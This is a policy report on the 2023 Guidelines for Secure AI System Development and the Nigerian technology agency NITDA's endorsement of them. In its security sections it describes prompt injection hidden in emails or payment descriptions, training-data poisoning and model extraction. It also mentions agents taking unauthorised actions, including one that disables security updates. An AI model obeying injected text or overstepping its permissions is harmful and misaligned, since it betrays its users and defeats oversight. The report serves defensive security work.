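# NITDA and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

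## The guidelines, their authors and Nigeria's technology agency

The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* are a 20-page set of recommendations on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the drafting and developed the text with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They published the guidelines with 21 other agencies. CISA (2023) announced the release on 26 November 2023, and the NCSC announced it the next day. The publishers come from 18 countries, of which Nigeria, represented by the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), is the only one in Africa.

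The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and is the country's technical authority on cyber security. CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, describes itself in its press release as the nation's cyber defence agency and also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. Both exist to defend computer systems, while NITDA has a much broader job. The effect its endorsement could have in Nigeria depends partly on that job.

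### NITDA

NITDA says the Nigerian government created it in April 2001 to carry out the national information technology policy. The National Assembly of Nigeria later passed the *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007), and section 6 gives the agency fourteen functions. The first and widest is to create a framework for planning, researching, standardising, monitoring and regulating information technology in Nigeria. Others include writing guidelines for electronic government, advising public and private bodies, and speeding up the spread of the internet. None of the fourteen mentions AI, and security appears only in passing, in a clause on advising the government about technology legislation. AI comes under NITDA because the Act covers all information technology.

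Section 17 of the Act also makes it an offence for a person or company to fail to comply with guidelines and standards that NITDA prescribes in the course of its duties. Where the Act sets no other penalty, a first conviction can bring a fine of ₦200,000, a year in prison, or both, and later offences can bring a fine of ₦500,000, three years in prison, or both. NITDA's guidelines therefore have legal force under the Act, unlike the British and American Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which offer advice.

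The federal ministry responsible for communications and the digital economy supervises NITDA. Broadly, the ministry leads on policy, and NITDA implements it and regulates the sector. According to NITDA's *Mandate*, the agency is also the clearing house for information technology procurement across the public sector. On paper, then, it can influence the security of AI systems both by writing rules for the industry and by attaching conditions to what the government buys.

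The president appoints NITDA's director general for four years, renewable once. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, whom the Nigerian press usually calls Inuwa, has held the post since August 2019, as Omoniyi reported in *Tinubu reappoints NITDA Director and new special adviser on technology*. President Bola Tinubu confirmed his second term about six weeks before the Guidelines came out. It runs from 2023 to 2027, according to Oluka (2023), in *Tinubu Stamps Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi's Reappointment as DG NITDA*. Inuwa was still in office in November 2026, when allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) carried his remarks at a technology event in Kano. He has led NITDA since before the endorsement, so a change of director general cannot explain what the agency did or failed to do with it.

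By 2023 NITDA also had a specialist AI body, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), which opened in Abuja on 13 November 2020 with a digital fabrication laboratory attached. NCAIR describes itself as one of NITDA's special purpose vehicles and promotes research on emerging technologies and their practical use in areas of national interest. Its research areas include natural language processing, computer vision, farming, health, drones and, last on its list, "Security AI". Its national director, the economist and data scientist Olubunmi Ajala, has worked on an international scientific report on AI safety. The centre gave NITDA people who understood the technology, but its stated purposes are innovation, entrepreneurship and jobs, and defending AI systems is at most a small part of its work.

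### From a speech to a joint publication

In June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then chief executive of the NCSC, gave a speech at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. She compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, when people assumed the network would be benign and gave little thought to security. Attackers still exploit weaknesses from those years. Cameron (2023), in *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, warned that AI could go the same way if developers counted on adding security later. She also objected to leaving individual users with all the risk and wanted vendors to take on more of it.

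The British government then held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, 28 countries, including Nigeria, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI. Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* names Bosun Tijani, the minister for communications and the digital economy, as Nigeria's representative. Most of the declaration concerns "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology, and resolved to cooperate on research and on policies suited to each country's circumstances.

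The Guidelines came out just over three weeks after the summit ended, and the NCSC presented the two as a sequence. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post from the centre's policy staff, Claire W recalls that the summit stressed building security in from the start, and calls this the key principle behind the new document. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* also traces the effort to Cameron's speech. The speech is probably the better guide to the effort's origin, because three weeks is very little time to draft a technical text and clear it with 23 agencies. The work was almost certainly under way before the Bletchley summit began.

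The Declaration is a political statement by governments, mostly about the most advanced models, while the Guidelines are technical advice from agencies and cover every kind of machine learning system. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Kenya and Rwanda, but no agency from either country is among the publishers of the Guidelines. Agencies from Czechia, Estonia, New Zealand, Norway and Poland are among the publishers, although those countries are not on the original Bletchley list. Attending the summit did not determine who published the Guidelines, so NITDA's participation was a separate step from the minister's.

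Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the text. Eleven are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and Palantir. Four are university centres, two at Stanford and one each at Georgetown and Carnegie Mellon. Two are research institutes, RAND in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The acknowledgements do not specify what each contributed. Several of the companies sell systems that the advice covers, so their involvement gave the drafters practical knowledge and gave the industry a say in what counts as reasonable. No Nigerian or other African company or university is on the list, so any Nigerian views that shaped the text came through NITDA.

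### What the document counts as AI, and how attackers exploit it

The NCSC and CISA use "AI" to mean only machine learning. For example, a bank could screen loan applications using a rule written by a programmer, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their income. Or it could train a model on thousands of past loans to find patterns that distinguish good borrowers from bad. The Guidelines cover the trained model but not hand-written rules, however sophisticated.

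Learning from data creates weaknesses that the hand-written rule does not have. To change the rule's outcome, an attacker must break into the computer or find a mistake in the code, and a programmer can read the rule and repair it. The model's pattern is instead a mass of numbers that training produced from whatever data went in. Cameron pointed out that even the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fully know what happens inside them. An attacker can therefore change the model's outcome through its training data or inputs, without touching the code.

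Specialists call the exploitation of such weaknesses adversarial machine learning. The term covers weaknesses in the hardware, working procedures and suppliers behind a system as well as in the model. Attacks can degrade the model's predictions, let users do things they have no permission to do, and leak sensitive information about the model. AI systems also face the usual threats, since they run on computers that someone can break into with a stolen password.

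The guidelines give two kinds of attack as examples. The first, prompt injection, affects large language models, which respond to a written request or "prompt". For example, an office assistant might summarise the day's emails, including one from a stranger that tells the assistant to leave out every message from the accounts department. The model receives its owner's request and the email as the same kind of text, so it may follow the stranger's instruction as though its owner had written it.

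Data poisoning happens earlier, while the system is learning. For example, a fraud detection model learns from old transactions that bank staff have marked as genuine or fraudulent. Someone who adds false labels to those records can teach the model to treat a particular type of fraud as genuine. The model may still work well on everything else, which makes the damage hard to notice. The NCSC and CISA also count corrupting user feedback as data poisoning, because many systems keep learning from their users' reactions.

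The guidelines call for AI systems to be "secure by design", which means that makers build security into a product from the start and take responsibility for how well it protects customers. A related principle, "secure by default", means shipping the product with its safest settings already on. The guidelines place the duty on makers because users usually cannot see enough of a system, or do not know enough about it, to judge the risks themselves. According to the guidelines, this approach takes significant resources throughout a product's life but should prevent expensive redesigns later.

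The guidelines are written for "providers" of AI systems. A provider is anyone, including a public authority, who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. A start-up in Lagos that builds a customer service tool on a foreign company's model is therefore a provider, and so is a Nigerian ministry that commissions a chatbot for its own website. The primary audience is providers who use hosted models or access them through an external interface.

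Security here means protecting an AI system from people who want to steal from it, disrupt it or manipulate it, which is narrower than safety or fairness. A recruitment model that no intruder has ever touched can still discriminate against women because it learned from decisions that did. A provider could therefore follow every recommendation in the guidelines and still produce an unfair system. The guidelines place tests of safety and fairness outside their scope, but call cyber security a "necessary precondition" of safety, privacy, fairness and reliability. This claim is sensible if it is about assurance, because when outsiders can alter the data or the model, an earlier fairness test is poor evidence of how the system behaves now. Taken literally, it goes too far, since an unprotected system can treat people fairly for as long as nobody attacks it.

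### Nigeria in November 2023

When NITDA endorsed the Guidelines, Nigeria had no law specifically on AI. In *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, Adaramola reports that a 2021 bill to create a regulator for AI and robotics research never passed the legislature. Two more bills entered the House of Representatives in 2023 and passed a first reading. One was on AI and robotics sciences, and the other was on controlling the use of AI.

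Nigeria's national AI policy was also unfinished. NITDA had completed the first draft in March 2023 with 63 volunteer experts, whom it picked from 351 applicants. Inuwa said the draft covered seven areas, including security and the building of safe and responsible AI, according to Techeconomy's *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Ready for Transmission to FEC* (2023). These concerns were on NITDA's agenda eight months before the Guidelines appeared, so finding them in later Nigerian documents is weak evidence of foreign influence.

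The draft still had to go to the ministry and then to the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet. In August, Tijani announced plans for a national AI strategy, and in October the government launched a research scheme offering grants to 45 start-ups and researchers. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* reported that the country still had no official strategy or regulatory framework at the time of the Bletchley summit. Rwanda already had a national AI policy, dating from April 2023, and had set aside about $76.5 million for five years of work on it. Nigeria's ministry released a draft strategy in August 2024, according to Mondaq (2024), and the OECD dates the strategy's publication to September 2025.

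Nigeria did have a new data protection law, which the president signed on 12 June 2023. Organisations that handle personal data must secure it in proportion to its amount and sensitivity, and the law suggests encryption and regular risk assessments. They have 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach likely to put people's rights at risk. Before collecting people's data, they must also tell them about any automated decision-making and its likely consequences, a duty that applies to many AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* explains these provisions in detail.

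That law also narrowed NITDA's remit. The agency had issued the country's main data protection rules in 2019, which shows that it could regulate a whole field under its general powers. The 2023 Act kept those rules in force but treats them as if a separate body, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, had issued them. NITDA, which endorsed the Guidelines, was therefore no longer in charge of the security duties closest to them. Those duties also apply only to personal data, so the law would not cover the poisoning of a crop forecasting model trained on satellite images of fields.

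## What the guidelines recommend

The Guidelines contain 17 recommendations, arranged in four stages from design to daily operation. Each describes a provider that already follows it, in sentences such as "You treat logs as sensitive data", so readers can compare their own organisation with the description.

### Who is responsible

In the simplest arrangement, the provider of an AI system prepares the data, develops the algorithm, and designs, deploys and maintains the system, while the user supplies inputs and receives outputs. The NCSC and CISA say this arrangement is becoming less common. Providers now build other firms' software, data and models into their own products. A company can therefore be the user of one system and the provider of another, and end customers struggle to tell who is responsible for security.

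The agencies apply the secure by design principle to the whole supply chain, so whoever provides a component should take responsibility for security further down it. If providers cannot remove a risk, they should tell users what risk they and their own customers are accepting, and how to use the component safely. This rule is fairly generous to providers, since disclosing such a risk discharges their responsibility for it even if the customer can do little with the information.

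A hypothetical Nigerian bank builds a customer assistant on a foreign company's language model, which runs on the company's computers and which the bank reaches over the internet. Customers type questions into the bank's app, and the assistant can look up their transactions and block a lost card. The bank is a user of the model but the provider of the assistant, which it offers under its own name. The foreign company should therefore be responsible for the model, and the bank for everything it builds around it. The agencies recommend treating AI security risks as critical where a breach could leak confidential information, as a breach of this assistant clearly could.

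### Secure design

The four design recommendations concern staff awareness, threat modelling, designing for security and the choice of model. Senior leaders should understand the main threats, and developers should keep up with new ones so they can advise the people who decide which risks to take.

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack the system, how they would do it and who would be harmed. For example, a fraudster could send one of the bank's customers ₦100 with a payment description that contains an instruction to the assistant. This prompt injection would reach the assistant when the customer asked for a summary of recent payments. Developers who considered only what customers type would miss this attack.

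Secure design starts with asking whether the task needs AI. If it does, the provider should restrict what the system can do, so that a successful attack achieves little. The bank could let the assistant see only the account of the customer who has logged in, and require the customer to confirm a card block on a separate screen. Ordinary software enforces both limits, so they hold even if someone has manipulated the model.

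A downloaded model file can carry code that runs when a computer loads it, so the agencies recommend scanning and isolating it like any other untrusted software. The bank avoids this danger by keeping the model on its supplier's systems, but this means its customers' messages leave its own. The Guidelines suggest controls on such data, such as requiring users to log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive.

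The choice of model affects security because large, complex models are harder to interpret, which makes it harder to find out why one has gone wrong. If most customers ask the same fifty questions, the bank might do better with a small model that matches each question to an answer its staff have written. Such a model could pick the wrong answer, but an attacker could not make it write a new one.

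### Secure development

During development, the provider should secure its supply chain, protect its assets, document the system and manage technical debt. It should hold AI suppliers to the same standards as its other software suppliers. For its most important systems, it should be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier doesn't meet those standards. The bank's alternative could be a second model or its call centre.

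Assets include some that a company might not think to protect, such as prompts, user feedback, logs and internal assessments of a model's weaknesses. Those assessments would show an attacker where the model is weak, and the bank's logs would contain customers' names and transactions. The provider should also track versions so that it can restore a sound one after an attack.

Documentation should cover where the training data came from, what the system is for, how it might fail and what standing instructions its developers have given it. These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public dataset, a provider with good records can check whether its system was trained on that data.

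Technical debt is the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. Suppose the bank's developers add a line to the assistant's instructions every time it makes a mistake. After a year the instructions are several pages long, and nobody knows which lines still matter. The agencies accept some debt as reasonable, but they expect AI projects to have a lot of it because teams work fast and have few established protocols to follow.

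### Secure deployment

The five deployment recommendations cover infrastructure, model protection, incident plans, release and settings. For infrastructure, the guidelines give the conventional advice to control access to models, data and training systems, and to keep sensitive code and data in separate environments. This advice applies during research as well as after launch.

An attacker can copy a model or reconstruct some of its training data without breaking into the computer that holds it, by sending the model many questions and using the recorded answers. The guidelines therefore recommend that providers monitor queries for such attempts and block them.

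The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes to guard against tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. If the developer shares the hash as soon as training ends, anyone who later receives the file can check that it hasn't changed. The check cannot detect poisoned training data, because the damage was already in the file when the developer calculated the hash. The bank cannot use the check either, because it never holds the file and must rely on the supplier.

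The agencies recommend offline backups, staff trained to handle AI incidents, and incident plans that treat attacks as inevitable. They also want providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Free logs would matter to the bank because some evidence of any attack would be on the supplier's computers.

Before release, providers should test the system's security, including by red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The bank could hire people to hide instructions in payment descriptions and see what the assistant does. The agencies would ideally have providers build in the most secure setting as the only option. Providers should also state which parts of security users are responsible for and how the provider uses, stores and accesses people's data.

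### Secure operation and maintenance

Once the system is running, the provider should monitor its behaviour and inputs, manage updates and share lessons with others. Monitoring should be good enough to distinguish an attack from a harmless change in behaviour, such as one caused by customers asking about a new product. Logging inputs helps investigators trace an attack but also creates a store of private conversations, so the agencies recommend logging them in line with privacy and data protection requirements.

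The Guidelines recommend automatic updates by default, but they also recommend treating major changes to data, models or prompts as new versions, because any of these can change how a system behaves. These two recommendations can conflict. If the supplier replaced the model overnight, the bank's test results would no longer apply to the model its customers were using. The agencies suggest preview access and numbered versions, which would let the bank test the new model before switching to it.

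Sharing lessons includes letting outside researchers look for and report weaknesses, and publishing warnings when other organisations need to know. A Nigerian bank that discovered the attack that uses payment descriptions could warn other banks before fraudsters tried it on them.

### What the bank should ask its supplier

The bank can follow much of this advice itself but depends on the company that runs the model for the rest.

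| Stage | What the bank controls | What only the supplier controls | What the bank should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What the assistant can see and do | How the model was trained, and on what data | Evidence of the supplier's own security, and a clear answer on whether it trains on customers' messages |
| Development | Its own code, prompts and records | Records of the model's data and components | Documentation of sources, limits and known failures |
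| Deployment | Customer logins and tests of the finished assistant | Protection of the model and its files | Security test results, free audit logs and a deadline for reporting incidents |
| Operation | Monitoring of conversations, and the power to switch the assistant off | When and how the model changes | Advance notice, preview access and numbered versions |

Most of these requests follow from the Guidelines, but the requests for test results and a reporting deadline go beyond them. The bank has good reason to want the deadline because it has 72 hours under Nigerian law to report a serious breach of personal data to the regulator.

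The Guidelines give the bank no right to any of this. A large model company may offer the same terms to every customer, and one Nigerian bank is unlikely to change them. If the supplier refuses, the bank can go elsewhere or reduce what the assistant can do.

### Is the advice too general?

The Guidelines set no thresholds and provide for no audits or penalties. For example, they call for "appropriate and effective security evaluation" before release but do not specify how much testing is enough, so a bank that tests for an afternoon and one that tests for three months could both say they had followed the advice.

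A Reuters story in Insurance Journal described the guidelines' recommendations as mostly general and said they avoid the harder questions of which uses of AI are appropriate and how companies gather their data. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called them "common sense suggestions" that repeat long-held principles, and "the barest of outlines" of what technology managers need to do. The article still recommended the document as a reminder of the basics and a starting point for a company's own security manual.

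The complaint that the guidelines repeat familiar advice is fair for infrastructure, incident planning and technical debt. The agencies say they aligned the text closely with existing guidance on secure software. The complaint is less fair for the advice on untrusted model files, models being copied through queries, and protecting prompts, because these problems arise from machine learning and an ordinary software checklist could easily omit them.

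The best reply to the complaint about generality is that readers and their systems vary too much for one fixed rule. The 17 recommendations apply both to a bank with millions of accounts and to a start-up that identifies crop diseases from photographs. A single limit on queries, or a set number of days of testing, would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The NCSC and CISA accept that not every recommendation will apply directly to every organisation, and advise readers to consider their own uses and likely attackers. This variety explains why the guidelines set no uniform numbers, but not why they offer no way to check whether a provider has done what it says.

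Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, defended the document on different grounds, telling Reuters that it was the first affirmation that AI should be about more than attractive features, speed to market and low costs. On this view, the number of countries that agreed to the document matters more than its level of detail.

The guidelines offer no methods for reducing bias in models or for helping consumers identify AI-generated material, and they explicitly leave fairness tests out of scope. In an early comment to SiliconANGLE, however, Kevin Surace, chair of the technology start-up Token, said that they address both topics.

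### From guidelines to a standard

Later documents are more specific. According to *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the British government drafted a voluntary code of practice based on the Guidelines. It consulted on the code from May to August 2024. The consultation drew 123 responses, according to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Of these, 80% supported the government's approach and 11% opposed it. The main request was for more guidance on implementing the code.

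The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life. The government published the final version in January 2025 with an implementation guide. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and mostly assigns them to developers, who create or adapt systems; system operators, who put systems into use; and data custodians, who control the data. The bank in the example would be both a developer and a system operator.

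The code would also strengthen the bank's position. Operators that choose a poorly documented model must write down their reasons and share them with users. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and developers should share their own test findings with operators. The code binds only organisations that choose to follow it.

Britain took the code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2025) released a technical specification in April 2025 that expands the 13 principles into 72 that organisations can track. In December, ETSI published a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, describes the standard as building on both the Guidelines and the code. The standard lists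 the Guidelines as a reference for seven of its 13 principles.

A companion ETSI document explains how to assess whether an AI system conforms to the standard. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally. That deadline does not apply to Nigeria, but a Nigerian bank could still write the standard into a contract with a foreign supplier. This would be more useful to the bank than a promise to follow the Guidelines, because an auditor could check the system against definite criteria.

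### Has the text kept up?

The Guidelines do not appear to have changed. At their launch, Claire W wrote that the NCSC and CISA had committed to reviewing them regularly. The copy on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) lists 27 November 2023 as both the publication date and the last update, and ETSI's December 2025 standard still cites the 2023 text. The agencies may have reviewed the text and decided to leave it unchanged. They have published their newer advice in separate documents.

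Much of that advice concerns AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Only a few lines of the Guidelines apply to agents, mainly those about restricting the actions an AI component can trigger. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice while it worked on formal guidance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre warned against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards and wanted organisations to be able to stop an agent immediately.

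American agencies have turned to the question of how to respond when prevention fails. In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the US standards institute NIST listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). In December, CISA issued advice on defending against attackers who use AI, covered in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

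*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives the most detailed advice on building and running agents. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. All six had published the 2023 Guidelines, but NITDA is not an author this time. The guide also considers harm that involves no attacker. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

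One of its scenarios closely resembles the bank's assistant. An organisation lets an agent sort customer requests and look up accounts, then connects an outside scheduling tool without properly checking its access. An attacker takes over the tool, uses permissions granted at start-up to reach account management functions, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request and isolating the agents from each other would limit the damage.

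The 2026 guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The bank should therefore probably not give the assistant any access to customers' accounts, although the 2023 guidelines would allow it to read transactions and block cards under suitable restrictions.

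## What kind of commitment NITDA's endorsement was

NITDA's name appears in the Guidelines' list of publishers, in the NCSC's press release and in Claire W's blog post. The list has 23 agencies from 18 countries, with three from the United States, two each from Estonia, Japan and Poland, and one from each of the other 14 countries. Officials and reporters counted them in several ways. The "21 other" agencies in the NCSC's announcement are all the publishers except the NCSC and CISA, so they include two other American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The "17 other countries" are all except Britain, so they include the United States.

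Some published versions of these numbers are wrong. The NCSC's press release lists only 22 agencies because it omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and Claire W's post lists Singapore's agency twice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) lists 17 countries besides Britain and the United States, which would make 19. TechRepublic correctly reported 16 besides those two.

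The NCSC said that the agencies came from the Global South as well as the G7, while CISA's version of the same sentence mentions only the G7. Nigeria and Chile are the clearest examples of Global South countries on a list of mostly wealthy American allies. The British therefore had a reason to want NITDA's name on the document, whatever NITDA hoped to gain from it.

### What co-sealing means

The agencies used several terms for their involvement in the Guidelines. The NCSC announced that agencies abroad would "endorse and co-seal" the Guidelines, then called them "signatories". The Guidelines call them both "international partners" and "authoring agencies". Singapore's Cyber Security Agency described the Guidelines as British-led and endorsed by 23 agencies. According to the Japanese foundation SOFTIC, Japan's cyber security centre announced that it had signed the document. The NSA (2023)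 classed the document as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet", its label for technical advice.

An agency co-seals guidance when it puts its name and emblem on a text that another agency has led, vouching for the advice to its own public. The practice is routine among cyber security agencies. The Czech agency NÚKIB, which also published the Guidelines, later co-sealed three Australian-led documents on designing computer systems that can withstand attack. NÚKIB's *The National Cyber and Information Security Agency of the Czech Republic Co-Seals* uses "signed" for what its Canadian, Japanese, Korean and other partners did, so "signed" and "co-sealed" mean the same thing in this setting. HSToday's *CISA, NCSC UK, and Global Partners Issue Advisory* describes another co-sealed text, an April 2026 warning about covert networks linked to the Chinese government.

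### Treaties, declarations and regulations

A treaty, such as the African Union's June 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data protection, is an agreement that binds states under international law. Under section 12 of Nigeria's constitution, a treaty has the force of law in Nigeria only once the National Assembly has enacted it. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments stated shared concerns and intentions without taking on legal duties. A domestic regulation comes from a body with legal power over the people the regulation addresses. NITDA used its own powers in 2020 to issue guidelines on how public institutions should manage personal data, as the law firm OAL notes.

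| Act | Who makes it | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States | African Union convention of 2014 | Legal duties for the states that join |
| Political declaration | Governments | Bletchley Declaration | Political promises only |
| Co-sealing of guidance | Government agencies | The Guidelines | Nothing, though the agency vouches for the advice |
| Domestic regulation | A body with legal authority | NITDA's 2020 guidelines on personal data | Duties for the organisations it covers |

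NITDA endorsed the Guidelines by co-sealing them. The Guidelines list agencies rather than states, and they have no signature page, no procedure for joining or leaving, and no date of entry into force. The British Crown holds the copyright. The publishers provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for harm from its use, except where the law requires it.

The endorsement therefore gave Nigeria no legal duty, deadline or reporting requirement, and it gave no outside body the power to penalise the country. It also placed no new duties on Nigerian companies. NITDA did not become responsible for keeping the guidelines up to date, since only the NCSC and CISA promised to review them.

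Co-sealing the Guidelines probably did not turn the British text into Nigerian rules, even though it is an offence in Nigeria to ignore guidelines that NITDA prescribes. NITDA endorsed the advice but did not prescribe it, and the Guidelines are written as recommendations. Many of them are also too loose for a court to say exactly when a company had broken them. If NITDA wanted to make the advice binding, the obvious way would be to rewrite it as requirements and issue them under its own name.

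The Guidelines could still gain some legal weight indirectly. Many American laws require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, and how those words apply to AI is mostly unsettled. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that regulators might use the Guidelines as a baseline. Nigeria's data protection regulator could do the same when it judges whether a company has protected personal data well enough. It wouldn't need NITDA's endorsement to do so, but having it would make the choice easier to defend.

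### Easterly's case for a non-binding text

Jen Easterly argued that the number of countries matters in itself, and her argument doesn't depend on enforcement. A company that sells AI systems in several countries can easily ignore advice from one government. But if agencies in 18 countries ask for the same thing, customers can cite a common text when they negotiate, and regulators can use it as a starting point for later rules.

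The British code of practice and the European standard that grew out of the Guidelines give this argument some support. But they are weak evidence that the number of countries mattered, because Britain drove that work and might have done so with three co-sealers instead of 22.

Easterly also overstated what the agencies had agreed. In the Reuters story that Insurance Journal carried, she called the Guidelines an agreement that security is the most important thing at the design phase. The Guidelines call security a "core requirement" but don't rank it above the other things they ask developers to consider, which include functionality, user experience, performance and legal requirements.

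The endorsement is also weak evidence of intent, because co-sealing required very little of NITDA. An agency with no plans to act on the advice could have endorsed it as readily as one with a full programme ready. The endorsement shows that NITDA was willing to be associated with the principle of secure by design, but only its later actions could show how much the principle mattered to it.

### What the press got wrong

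Some of the confusion about the document's status began with officials. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US secretary of homeland security, called the Guidelines "an historic agreement". Reuters attributed similar words to a senior American official but also described the agreement as non-binding. In Nigeria, Lagos Metropolitan called it an "international pact" but said it was non-binding and had no specific enforcement measures.

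Other reports left out that qualification. Njoya (2023), in *Nigeria and 17 Other Countries Sign Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, wrote that countries had signed an agreement which "stipulates" that companies must build security into their systems. The Guidelines do use the word "must", but only in advice that companies are free to reject.

Njoya also attributed China's exclusion to US sanctions. The Guidelines and the British and American press releases mention neither China nor sanctions. No Chinese agency is on the list, but that doesn't show that anyone kept China out or that China wanted to take part. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration earlier the same month, so Britain was at least willing to work with it on a political statement about AI.

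Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* makes a different mistake, naming Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that endorsed and co-sealed the document. All 23 publishers are public bodies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI appear only in the acknowledgements, as contributors, and Amazon doesn't appear there at all. A company that endorsed the Guidelines would have publicly accepted them as a description of good practice, whereas a contributor may only have commented on a draft. A security adviser quoted in the same article correctly said that the European Union was absent, although agencies from six of its member states took part.

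Mondaq described the endorsers outside Britain and the United States as national cyber security and intelligence agencies, which is accurate for most of them but not for NITDA.

### Why NITDA?

Japan's secretariat for science, technology and innovation policy and Poland's digital ministry also had responsibilities beyond cyber security, but in each country a body with a cyber security role endorsed the Guidelines too. Nigeria was the only country represented only by a general information technology agency.

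The Office of the National Security Adviser was a more obvious candidate than NITDA to co-seal the guidelines for Nigeria. The Cybercrimes Act of 2015 makes the office responsible for coordinating the country's security and enforcement agencies on cybercrime, maintaining a national computer emergency response team, and coordinating Nigeria's part in international cyber security cooperation. Co-sealing guidance with 22 other agencies fits the last of these duties well.

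Ikuero (2022), in *Preliminary Review of Cybersecurity Coordination in Nigeria*, describes the national team, ngCERT, as the country's top office for managing cyber security, with authority over sector teams. Ikuero worked at ngCERT and so had some interest in presenting it this way, but the Act supports the description. NITDA, the Defence Space Administration and the communications regulator each ran a sector team. ngCERT (2025) says it also puts organisations in touch with national response teams abroad and belongs to an international forum of such teams.

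NITDA still had experience in security work. Its Computer Emergency Readiness and Response Team was active before the Guidelines came out. In March 2023 the communications ministry named the team as one of the centres meant to keep Nigeria's cyberspace safe around the presidential election, according to ITPulse's *2023 election* (2023). A later profile by NITDA-CERRT (2025) describes a round-the-clock service that helps government bodies, and to some extent private companies, respond to attacks. It also issues warnings, trains people and audits organisations' security.

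The two teams' responsibilities overlap, since both serve government ministries and the general public. Falade and Osho (2026), in *Nigeria's Digital Sovereignty*, list the National Security Adviser's office, NITDA and the communications regulator among the institutions responsible for cyber security, and find that weak coordination between agencies still hampers investigations and prosecutions. A foreign agency looking for a Nigerian partner could therefore reasonably have approached more than one body.

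NITDA may have been the partner for several reasons. The Guidelines were about AI, and NITDA had an AI research centre and a draft national AI policy, while ngCERT mainly dealt with incidents. NITDA also answers to the ministry headed by Bosun Tijani, who had represented Nigeria at Bletchley a few weeks earlier, so British officials had a recent contact there. Another possible link is a British Standards Institution workshop in Abuja, where, according to Digital Times Nigeria, NITDA's director general spoke of closer collaboration with the British government on standards. The article doesn't connect the workshop with the Guidelines. NITDA's responsibility for AI is probably the best explanation, but no public record shows who approached whom, or whether NITDA consulted the National Security Adviser's office.

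NITDA has powers over regulation and procurement that ngCERT, as an incident coordinator, does not have. But NITDA could endorse the advice only on its own behalf, so its endorsement did not commit ngCERT or the banking and telecommunications regulators, whose help Nigeria would need to put the advice into practice across the economy.

### Did NITDA comment on the text or help to write it?

Searches found no statement on the Guidelines from NITDA or its ministry in November or December 2023, but they were not exhaustive, so one may exist. Lagos Metropolitan's coverage of the Guidelines quotes Easterly but no Nigerian official, and doesn't mention NITDA. By contrast, Daily Trust carried a comment from Tijani on the Bletchley Declaration.

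Some of the other endorsers did more to publicise the guidance. New Zealand's agency released the guidance from the NCSC and CISA with a statement by its deputy director-general, Lisa Fong, about the need for a common understanding of the risks. Japan's cyber security centre produced a provisional translation. If NITDA stayed silent, Nigerian developers would have had to learn about the guidance from the press or from foreign agencies.

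There is also little evidence about NITDA's part in the drafting. CISA's press release credits all 21 other agencies with cooperating on the text, and the phrase "authoring agencies" would cover NITDA too, but neither identifies anything that NITDA itself wrote or changed. The NCSC called the Guidelines "UK-developed" and said the foreign agencies had confirmed that they would endorse them, which suggests that some received a largely finished text.

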